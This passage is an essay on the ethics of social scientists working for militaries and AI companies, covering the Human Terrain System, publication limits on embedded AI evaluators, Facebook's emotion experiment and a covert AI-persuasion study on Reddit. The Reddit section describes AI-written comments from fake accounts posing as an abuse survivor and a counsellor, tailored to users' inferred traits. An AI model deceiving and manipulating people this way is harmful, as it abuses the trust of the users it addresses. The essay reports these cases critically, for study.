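An AI company can give its social scientists all the data on a chatbot's effects and still ignore their findings. People who refuse such jobs expect this, while people who accept them under conditions hope to change some decisions for the better, as the Thailand specialists said they hoped to. The view that researchers owe the same duties whoever pays them depends less on whether insiders influence decisions, because the duty to be honest with people applies even if managers don't listen.

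The clearest evidence of influence would be a record that dates a change in an institution's decision and links it to someone's research. Praise from a commander or an executive is weaker evidence, since people can like an adviser and still do what they had already planned. Even a real change may affect only how an institution pursues its goals, as when an army learns not to flood a farmer's field but keeps fighting the same war.

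The Human Terrain System is the best available test because it ran for more than seven years and researchers from several institutions interviewed the commanders who used it and the people who worked in it.

### How the teams worked

*The Human Terrain System* (2015), a US Army War College monograph by Christopher Sims, traces the programme of that name to roadside bombs in Iraq. Technical defences against the bombs mostly failed, so officials tried to learn about the society of the people who planted them. In 2005 they began testing a database of cultural information in Diyala province. The Iraqi researchers did not report their findings accurately, and the local brigade's staff had no time for another database. Steve Fondacaro, an Army colonel involved in the test, recommended sending experts instead. He later ran the Human Terrain System with the anthropologist Montgomery McFate.

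In June 2006 the Pentagon's anti-bomb organisation provided $20.4 million for a two-year trial with five teams. The first team joined a brigade of about 3,000 soldiers in Khost, in eastern Afghanistan, in February 2007. Within months, before the trial could show much, US commanders wanted 26 teams, one for every brigade and division in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The plan called for five members on each team: a leader, a cultural analyst, a regional specialist, a research manager and a "human terrain analyst". The cultural analyst was to be an anthropologist or sociologist who spoke the local language fluently. The regional specialist needed similar skills, and both needed at least a master's degree. The other three were to have military backgrounds. Teams interviewed local people, usually through interpreters and with soldiers nearby, and reported to the brigade's staff.

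Sims doubts that American universities had enough people who knew Iraq or Afghanistan, had done fieldwork and could cope with a war zone. The hiring was also chaotic. Green (2015), who managed the programme's personnel, recalled that its support contract left contractors in charge of most daily operations. At the end of 2009 the programme had 417 employees, of whom 49 had doctorates, according to the blog Circling the Lion's Den (2009). The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that assessed the programme on Congress's orders in 2010, found very few anthropology degrees among team members, according to Michael Davies's *The Truth About Human Terrain Teams* (2013). The former members Sims interviewed had studied subjects as varied as theology, geography and political science.

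Roberto González, the Network founder, put the programme's total cost at more than $725 million in CounterPunch's *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System*. The historian Brian Price, who thinks much better of the programme, gives a figure of up to $800 million in *Human Terrain at the Crossroads* (2017). Attacks killed three of its social scientists, Michael Bhatia, Nicole Suveges and Paula Loyd, between May 2008 and January 2009. Loyd had doubted the data her team was collecting because Afghans were answering through an interpreter while armed soldiers stood around them.

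### The objections of 2007 and 2009

The AAA's executive board published its objections on 31 October 2007, when the programme had been in the field for less than a year. The board had not systematically studied the teams and relied on public information and advice from the commission then examining security work. It argued that the job itself would push anthropologists into breaking the association's code (American Anthropological Association, 2007).

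The programme in which anthropologists travelled with soldiers drew five objections. The anthropologists could not always make clear who they were and what they were doing. Their loyalty to a military unit could conflict with their loyalty to the people they studied. Villagers might not feel free to refuse an interview in a war zone, so their consent would mean little. Commanders could use what the anthropologists told them to choose targets. The programme could also endanger anthropologists who had no part in it.

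Only the objection about targets concerns what the army did with the research, and it applies only if commanders used that research. If they ignored the teams, villagers were safe from that harm but got none of the protection that the programme's supporters promised. Fondacaro thought the critics had set an impossible standard, since the programme would have had to show that nobody could use its work to target anyone. He told Sims that most major works of anthropology would fail the same test. He has a point about published books, but they do not go straight to officers planning operations in the villages they describe.

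Davies reports that a few commanders demanded help with targeting and that the teams refused. González cites a case in which an employee supported interrogations in Afghanistan. Even a refusal protects villagers only from requests the researcher hears about, and teams often wrote reports that other staff could consult later.

The AAA's commission studied the programme and reported in December 2009. Circling the Lion's Den quotes its conclusion that research was no longer "a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology" when it was determined by military missions, lacked outside review, took place in a war, served counterinsurgency, and involved interviewees who might feel coerced. The commission wanted the AAA to tell job seekers that the programme was incompatible with the discipline's ethics, according to the website of the documentary Human Terrain. It also worried that the programme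 would come to define what "anthropology" meant inside the Defense Department.

The commission judged the job by its conditions, much as it had judged imaginary jobs in 2007, and it still did not rule out all work with the military. None of its five features concerns results. A team would have failed for the same reasons whether it saved many lives or did nothing useful. Defenders of the programme have mostly answered with evidence about its usefulness, so the two sides have often argued about different questions.

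### What the commanders thought

The most famous claim for the programme came from Colonel Martin Schweitzer, whose brigade had the first team. In October 2007 *The New York Times* quoted his estimate that the team had reduced the need for combat operations in his area by 60 percent. Schweitzer said this left his soldiers freer to improve security, health care and education. Sims adds that the team's knowledge of tribal politics helped calm complicated feuds. But fighting can decline for many reasons, and Schweitzer could not compare his brigade with one in the same area that had no team.

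The same team interviewed people in Ghazni province in the summer of 2007, and Sims writes that the interviews were valuable for planning an offensive to drive the Taliban out of a district there. This is quite good evidence of influence, but it is the kind that members of the Network had pledged not to have, because the research helped the army plan an attack.

Brian Price counts four studies in which commanders credited their teams with reducing the use of force and improving counterinsurgency work. In one of them, which Davies co-wrote at the National Defense University, a large majority of the commanders interviewed thought their team effective. The assessment that Congress ordered and studies by West Point and the Institute for Defense Analyses also found that most commanders valued their teams. Critics who call the programme worthless have to explain why so many of the commanders it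 served disagreed.

There are some reasons to discount the praise. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, and General David Petraeus both backed the programme, and Sims thinks this may have coloured what senior officers said. The samples were also small. The National Defense University researchers interviewed nine commanders and added 19 from another study. Davies (2016) acknowledges in *Institutional Failure* that team members judged their own teams much more harshly than the commanders did. Unlike a commander reading a summary, the team members had seen how the interviews went.

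Some commanders were scathing. An army investigation recorded one in Iraq who never looked at his team's work and thought its surveys made local people anxious. Davies complains that *USA Today* treated this one officer as representative of the programme, although the studies were more favourable. He is right about the balance of opinion, but he is defending his own research.

Davies's best evidence is two cases from Afghanistan in which researchers who were not experts on the country changed what soldiers did. One team member traced a network of irrigation workers on whom a district's economy depended, and persuaded the unit to stop interfering with the water. Another found that the army's purchases of materials for a base had raised local prices so much that residents thought the soldiers were trying to starve them. Davies says both findings led to changes in procedure across the command.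 His article gives no dates or unit names, but the link from finding to decision is clear.

Connable (2009), a Marine intelligence officer, thought the army often worked such things out without a Human Terrain Team. He called several of the programme's advertised successes common sense, including a plan to meet local mullahs, a tribal congress to hear grievances and a volleyball net to build rapport with villagers. He wrote that hundreds of army and Marine staffs had been doing such things for years. Connable wanted the military to train more of its foreign area officers, who study a region's language and culture for years. He conceded that there were too few of them, with fewer than 20 Middle East specialists on active duty in the Marine Corps in 2003. He had run a cultural programme for the Marines, so he was partly defending a rival programme. His argument is strong for examples like the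 volleyball net but weaker for the discovery about food prices.

Other evidence shows only that the teams were busy. Two former members of a team in Baghdad calculated that 80 percent of their brigade's civil engagement reports came from the team, but this figure does not show whether anyone acted on the reports.

### Decisions already made

Former members gave Sims a less flattering account of their influence. One had spent a month in Marjah, in southern Afghanistan, before a major offensive there, learning about the area's ethnic groups, leaders and drug trade. By then, the Marine regiment's planning was far along. The researcher warned that farmers would react badly and described the response as "sorry it's already done, we'll just figure it out as we go".

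This was partly a problem of timing. Commanders planned from reports that covered roughly the previous 24 hours, whereas a decent study of a district could take three months. Such a study was useless if the deadline was two weeks away. One analyst in Kandahar recalled seeing perhaps three Human Terrain briefings to the commander, about one a month. Many commanders also used their teams to collect basic facts about villages, which one of them compared to "using a squirt gun to fight a forest fire". This left less time for the analysis the programme was supposed to provide.

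Researchers had more chance of being heard when a commander asked the question. In 2011 the commander of a British battalion in Helmand asked Ryan Evans, an American social scientist on a Human Terrain Team, why operations in an area called Babaji had succeeded. Evans interviewed more than 30 residents and concluded that people had changed sides mainly because they had changed their minds about who was in control, not because they had become especially fond of the soldiers. The commander hoped to apply the lesson elsewhere, but Sims does not record him basing a later decision on it.

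Brian Price reports that the sociologist Paul Joseph of Tufts University interviewed team members and concluded that the programme failed because it did not alter the war's strategy. That is a high standard for a team of five attached to a single brigade, but it was the one that mattered to González and the Network, who objected to the occupation itself. In Davies's two cases, the army stopped interfering with the water and inflating food prices but continued the war, which fits Joseph's conclusion.

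Sims thought a team's quality depended mostly on who was in it, and he found no evidence that teams were more valuable in 2012 than in 2008, despite better training. He still wanted the army to keep employing social scientists, but in calmer places and earlier, while plans could still change. MIPB's *HTS Director's Message* shows that by 2011 the programme's managers were also preparing to support commands before a conflict began. Working this way would remove some of the danger and coercion, but it would also put anthropologists closer to decisions about where and how to fight, so it would do little to reassure the critics.

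None of the research that Sims, Davies and Brian Price describe compared raids or civilian deaths, the outcomes that mattered most to both sides, in similar districts with and without a team. The West Point researchers came closest by also interviewing commanders who had no team, but they were still comparing officers' opinions. Sims doubts that anyone will ever produce reliable figures, because the teams worked in different places with different people while the war kept changing. Davies has called for separate long-term studies of Iraq and Afghanistan that go beyond commanders' opinions. Iraqis and Afghans who lived near the brigades could have described whether the soldiers treated them differently.

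The programme ended on 30 September 2014. Davies attributes this to the end of US combat operations in Afghanistan, while González also blames the programme's reputation, Petraeus's disgrace and a new enthusiasm for big data. The army kept a small office in the US, with an officer, three social scientists and two technical specialists, to answer questions from units, but seven years of the programme had evidently not persuaded it that it needed embedded researchers. A senior intelligence adviser at the command that had run the programme said it should never again send social scientists to the battlefield, because it could not support them properly.

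### Inside AI companies

There is less evidence about AI companies, and most of it comes from the companies themselves or from people who have left. Anthropic's societal impacts team, which studies Claude's effects on people, works with the company's policy writers and with the staff who try to prevent misuse. Its evaluations may give it more direct influence than a Human Terrain Team had, because engineers can keep training a model until it does better on a test, whereas a Human Terrain Team's report could have an effect only if a brigade's staff read it and changed a plan.

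One documented change involves Clio, which, like Anthropic's Insights tool, sorts conversations without anyone reading them. Researchers on the team helped develop it. In late September 2024 it revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern did, and the company removed the accounts. The removal can be dated and clearly linked to the research.

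Removing spammers is an easy decision, though, because it protects the company's product and requires little sacrifice. The evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic had delayed a launch or given up a profitable feature because its social scientists found that it was hurting people. This may have happened without anyone announcing it. Companies publish their researchers' findings far more readily than the internal arguments that follow, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers won those arguments.

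Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years helping to shape how it built and priced its models. In a guest essay for *The New York Times*, she worried that people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs because they think it has no agenda, and that a company selling advertisements alongside those conversations would be tempted to manipulate its users. She did not object to advertising in itself. She had joined believing she could help OpenAI get ahead of the problems AI would cause, but came to think it had stopped asking the questions she was there to answer.

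OpenAI said it would label advertisements clearly, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, prevent them from influencing those answers, and keep conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules, but feared that the money would gradually lead the company to weaken them, as she thought had happened at Facebook. Nobody can settle that disagreement from the first few months of advertising. Her departure shows that an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI could not stop a decision that mattered to its revenue, but insiders may still have had some effect, since some of them may have argued for the rules.

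### When the customer is more powerful

If social scientists persuade a company to limit how people use its models, the limit does much less good if an important customer can make the company drop it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon recently tested this. The company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that it considers a danger to national security.

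The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling against it still stood.

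Anthropic went to court instead of giving up its limits. This is better evidence of sincerity than a published policy, because holding to the limits was expensive. But the company controls only its own products. The Pentagon can look for a supplier with fewer conditions, just as the army could hire political scientists when anthropologists stayed away. If the designation stands, other developers will also have a reason to concede such points before a dispute begins.

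The public record of the dispute does not show whether social scientists helped draw up the two limits, so it is not evidence of their influence. It does bear on how much their influence could achieve. When a single Human Terrain researcher refused to help with targeting, the commander could ask somebody else. Anthropic refused as a company, with lawyers and a great deal of money, and the government treated the refusal as a threat.

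## Who decides whether findings are published?

Social scientists who cannot change a company's decision may still be able to tell the public what is wrong with it, if they can publish. Inside an AI company, the employer usually decides whether they can. The employer can also shape what the public learns without falsifying anything.

### How accurate research can mislead

Suppose an economist at an AI company suspects that firms using its chatbot hire fewer young people. A manager can steer the economist towards another question, or approve this one but refuse access to the customer records needed to answer it. If the economist finishes a draft anyway, lawyers and press officers can ask for softer wording, hold the paper until lawmakers have voted on a bill about AI and jobs, or remove key figures as confidential. All of this can happen even if everything the company publishes is accurate.

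In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, the psychologist M. J. Crockett (2026) argues that technology companies also influence what university researchers study, because their funding encourages scientists to choose questions the companies will like. This can happen without a company rejecting any proposals.

Non-disclosure terms also cover outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with them. Testers needed written approval before publishing. Results from unreleased models and the contract terms themselves were confidential, so a tester who thought the terms too strict would have needed OpenAI's permission to explain why in public. One excerpt ended confidentiality after two years except for trade secrets, but a company may replace its models several times in that period. OpenAI said it reviewed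 drafts only for confidentiality and accuracy, never tied payment to results, and had approved several testers' reports.

Researchers paid in company shares have a reason to censor themselves, since an unfavourable paper could reduce the value of those shares. A company can also use shares to enforce silence. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms.

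### The economists at OpenAI

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. WIRED's four anonymous sources said this had contributed to at least two members of the economic research team leaving. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research. In a farewell message, he reportedly wrote that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. He declined to comment to WIRED.

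Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered Cunningham's concerns in a message to staff. He wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and had to build solutions too. This is reasonable to ask of a company, but it could also become a reason to hold back any paper on a problem the company does not yet know how to solve, and job losses may be such a problem.

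OpenAI denied suppressing any research. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) quotes its spokesperson Rob Friedlander as saying that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who is known for managing political damage. Neither article identifies a paper that OpenAI stopped. The reporting line does not show that it stopped one, but it puts the economists under an executive responsible for the company's public standing.

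Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research until October 2024, had made a milder complaint under his own name. He said that so many people now reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. His account suggests that a company can discourage research without anyone objecting to a particular result, because each extra reviewer adds time and another chance to ask for a change. OpenAI did help publish the study linking heavy ChatGPT use with loneliness, so it has not blocked all unfavourable findings. Outsiders could judge the dispute much better if they had a list of the studies the economists began and what became of each, but no company has to keep one.

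### Academics studying Facebook

Professors with university salaries have more freedom to disagree with a company, though they may still need its data. In 2020, Meta, then called Facebook, invited a group of academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the group. Meta covered the research costs but did not pay the academics. The academics registered their hypotheses in advance and had the final say over the text of their papers. Meta could object only on grounds of privacy or law. Meta's staff handled the raw data to protect users' privacy.

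The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. For one of them, the team cut posts from like-minded sources by roughly a third in the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users for three months and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, presented the papers as further evidence that its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

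Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, attended the team's meetings and published his assessment in *Science*. He found the studies rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model, because the academics had "independence by permission". Meta decided that the research would happen, set much of its agenda and understood the data far better than the academics, who therefore did not always know what to ask.

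The researchers argued that the safeguards had worked. Meta could not change their conclusions, and anyone could compare the papers with the plans the researchers had registered. The researchers could also point out that the experiments needed Meta's cooperation, because only the company could alter what thousands of people saw on Facebook. Wagner largely agreed that the work was good, but objected that the next group of researchers would have no right to the same terms.

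In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst showed in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's news feed around the 2020 election, which reduced the misinformation that users saw. In another of the experiments, the academics had compared this feed with one that showed posts in order of time, so their comparison group saw unusually little misinformation. The academics accepted that a different version of the feed might have produced different results, and said their paper had allowed for that. Meta did not interfere with the findings, but it controlled the platform that the academics were measuring. Under Anthropic's terms, outside groups that use its Insights tool face the same risk, however freely they can publish, because the company supplies both the model and the tool that sorts the conversations.

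### Evaluators inside the companies

Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In October 2026, METR's staff became the best-known embedded assessors, outside evaluators who are given staff-like access inside an AI company on agreed terms. Most embedded assessors test models rather than study people, but an ethnographer or economist who wanted to work inside a company without joining it would have to settle the same questions about publication.

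Anthropic cannot veto reports by the six METR employees it hosts, though it can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic announced the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

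The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

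Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep other developers from catching up. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had cut the evidence behind them, and it printed a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's estimate.

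Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic in November to ask about the redactions. In reply, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private wording. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told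 readers more. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but only someone who had read both versions could have seen what it left out.

This finding may not have been unwelcome, since Anthropic's chief executive was already warning that AI was speeding up research, and investors may like to hear it too. A better test came in May, when METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR published both its original review and an updated one reflecting the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so anyone can see what changed after the company responded.

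Redaction had mattered much less in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. The subjects differed, so the contrast does not prove that Anthropic became more secretive. But an evaluator who sees more of how a company builds its models will probably learn more that the company wants to hide from competitors. Deeper access can therefore make an evaluator's conclusions better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

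### OpenAI's terms

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Under a further condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish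 it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

That condition may do little damage to a test of a model, which Apollo can run again, but it would cripple the work of an ethnographer, whose evidence is mostly what people say and do. OpenAI would have most reason not to confirm sources such as an employee who described pressure to rush a launch. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before talking in any depth with employees whom the company has not approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no industry standards for such work exist yet.

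Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides what they can see. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to test. An independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but that committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

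Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He welcomed the programme as a whole but argued that it fell short of Altman's promise.

| Researchers | Can the company block a report? | What can it remove or delay? | What can readers learn about the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own economists | Yes, as their employer | Anything | Mainly what former staff reveal |
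| Testers under OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Yes, by withholding written approval | Confidential material, including results from unreleased models | Only what OpenAI allows |
| Academics in Meta's election studies | Not because of the results | Material that breaches privacy or the law | The terms, and Wagner's account of how they worked |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether they affected the findings |
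| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential evidence, and staff remarks it does not confirm; it may request delays | How redactions and refusals limit the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes, for results on internal-only models | Non-public information; it may request delays | What access OpenAI refused, and whether redactions mattered |

Apollo and Transluce can explain how OpenAI has limited them, whereas testers under the 2025 contracts needed permission even to describe their terms. This is an improvement, and it reveals very little about the company's trade secrets. Readers can also check for delays. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published on 5 November, so the company did not use its review to hold the report back for long. But outsiders cannot judge whether a redaction was necessary, or whether a company failed to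 show its assessors something they did not know to ask for.

### Disclosure rules in economics and medicine

Economists tightened their rules after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics pointed out that prominent academics had written about financial regulation without mentioning their paid work for financial firms. Since 2012, the American Economic Association's journals have required authors to name whoever funded a paper and any interested party that has paid them $10,000 or more in the previous three years. Authors must also state whether anyone else had the right to review the paper before its release. An economist on leave at Anthropic or Google would have to disclose all this when submitting to one of those journals, but not when writing for the company's website. Under its own conflict-of-interest policy, METR discloses in its reports any conflict it cannot remove.

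Disclosing a conflict of interest does not always make readers more careful. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. If the same holds for research, a note about an economist's shares may protect the economist's reputation more than it protects readers.

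Leading medical journals ask authors to describe the sponsor's part in designing a study and deciding to publish it. Since 2005 they have also generally refused to publish trials that were not registered before enrolling patients.

In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what medical journals had published. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made the drug look effective. Doctors who read only the journals would have thought that nearly every trial had succeeded. Turner's team could find the missing trials because companies have to submit their trials to the FDA when they apply to sell a drug. Byrne's committee had no such file to consult when it asked Anthropic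 about METR's evidence.

An AI company that tests small product changes every day could not usefully register every test, but it could register its larger studies of people, as the OpenAI and MIT researchers did before they studied loneliness among ChatGPT users. The economists who left OpenAI could then have pointed to a registered question the company never answered, instead of relying on what anonymous colleagues told a reporter.

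## Who can be harmed, and who has to consent?

A public register would help readers notice when a company drops a study, but it would not protect the study's participants or the people later affected by what the company learned. In 1971 American anthropologists wrote that their first duty was to the people they studied, and they usually had in mind a village or neighbourhood that the researcher knew well. It is much harder to say whom that duty covers when a psychologist's findings go into a chatbot that a billion people use.

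Some of the people this research can harm take part in experiments. Others only use a company's chatbot, and the company analyses their conversations. Far more people never appear in any data, but the company or somebody else treats them differently because of the findings. Existing rules protect participants best, users less, and the people affected later hardly at all. Even for participants, the protection has big gaps.

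### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University wanted to know whether moods spread without face-to-face contact. For some users, software left out some of the posts that contained a positive word, and for others, some of those that contained a negative word. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out of a given viewing. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random.

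People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and about four more negative words per ten thousand. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The differences are tiny, and people who write slightly gloomier posts are not necessarily sadder. But Kramer and his colleagues pointed out that at Facebook's size, even this small an effect would mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Anyone who viewed Facebook in English could be picked, possibly including teenagers and people with depression.

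The researchers treated Facebook's Data Use Policy, which everyone accepts when opening an account, as informed consent. When they published the study in June 2014, critics attacked that claim and the lack of meaningful outside review, according to *Emotional Contagion* in Bit by Bit. Verma, the journal's editor, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

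Facebook had not broken any US rule on human subjects. The main one, the Common Rule, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and the Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for products such as drugs. A company that experiments on its own website with its own money usually falls outside both.

A university partner can bring a company's study under review only if the university's staff do the part that counts as research on people. Guillory and Hancock helped to design the experiment and write the paper, but Facebook ran the experiment and Kramer analysed the data, so Cornell's review board decided that the project did not fall under its programme. A company can therefore avoid review without hiding anything, by doing the riskiest part itself. *United in Big Data?* reports scholars' opinions on such partnerships, and many respondents complained that they faced stricter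 rules than companies did. It also warns that academics could be accused of joining companies to escape those rules. Partnerships can still arrange a review, as OpenAI and MIT did when they had an outside board approve their study of ChatGPT users.

Some scholars defended Facebook. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* recounts that the ethicist Michelle Meyer thought the experiment acceptable and urged scientists to do more like it. Her strongest argument is that Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, without their consent, and would have kept doing so without knowing whether its choices made them unhappy. If outrage stops companies from publishing such tests, they may run them privately or change the product without testing. This is a good reason to want the research done, but it doesn't justify failing to tell people afterwards. Even under the Common Rule,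 a review board can waive consent when the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable, and it can ask the researchers to tell people later, which Facebook could have done with a message.

Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* notes that Facebook later admitted it had conducted the study the wrong way. In October 2014 the company set up an internal panel to review sensitive research, but its own staff would decide which studies the panel saw.

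### The covert bots on Reddit

Researchers connected with the University of Zurich ignored their ethics committee's advice in a study of how well AI could change people's minds in ordinary online discussion. They ran it on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

The researchers began with 34 human-looking accounts that posted AI-written comments. Within two weeks Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of them, according to Ho (2025) in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The other 13 together posted 10 to 15 times a day. The forum's moderators, writing as the CMV Mod Team (2025) in *META*, reported that one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a counsellor specialising in abuse, and another a Black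 man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate AI model guessed each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so that the bots could tailor their arguments.

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers falsely told the AI model that users had given informed consent. The bots wrote 1,783 comments over four months. According to The Decoder, the tailored comments succeeded 18 percent of the time, the highest rate of any kind the researchers tried.

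The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI content, so following this advice would have meant asking the moderators, who say they would have refused. But the advice was not binding, and the researchers neither told users nor followed the rules. According to the CMV Mod Team, they also switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

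The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm, and argued that asking for consent would have ruined the experiment. People behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and a real manipulator would not warn them. This scientific point is correct, and no later study with consent has fully solved the problem. But it doesn't explain why the researchers invented a rape survivor, a deception their question did not require.

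The moderators' best objection was that experiments on a community affect more than the people the researchers try to persuade. Many others read each thread, and they now have reason to wonder whether the next stranger's painful story is real. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell, who asked whether the forum could serve its purpose if people stopped trusting that they were talking to humans. No individual could have consented to that damage for everyone else. The moderators could have come closest to giving that consent, since users accept the forum's rules by taking part.

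The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it was over, and the moderators complained to the university. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but thought the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. The moderators told the forum in late April. Reddit announced formal legal demands, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. They also permanently stopped using the dataset, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university promised stricter review and consultation with online communities before future experiments.

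The university also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study after that, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. But the researchers had given the moderators a Zurich approval number. An AI company could exploit the same ambiguity by hiring a researcher whose plan a university has already approved, unless the approval lapses when the researcher moves.

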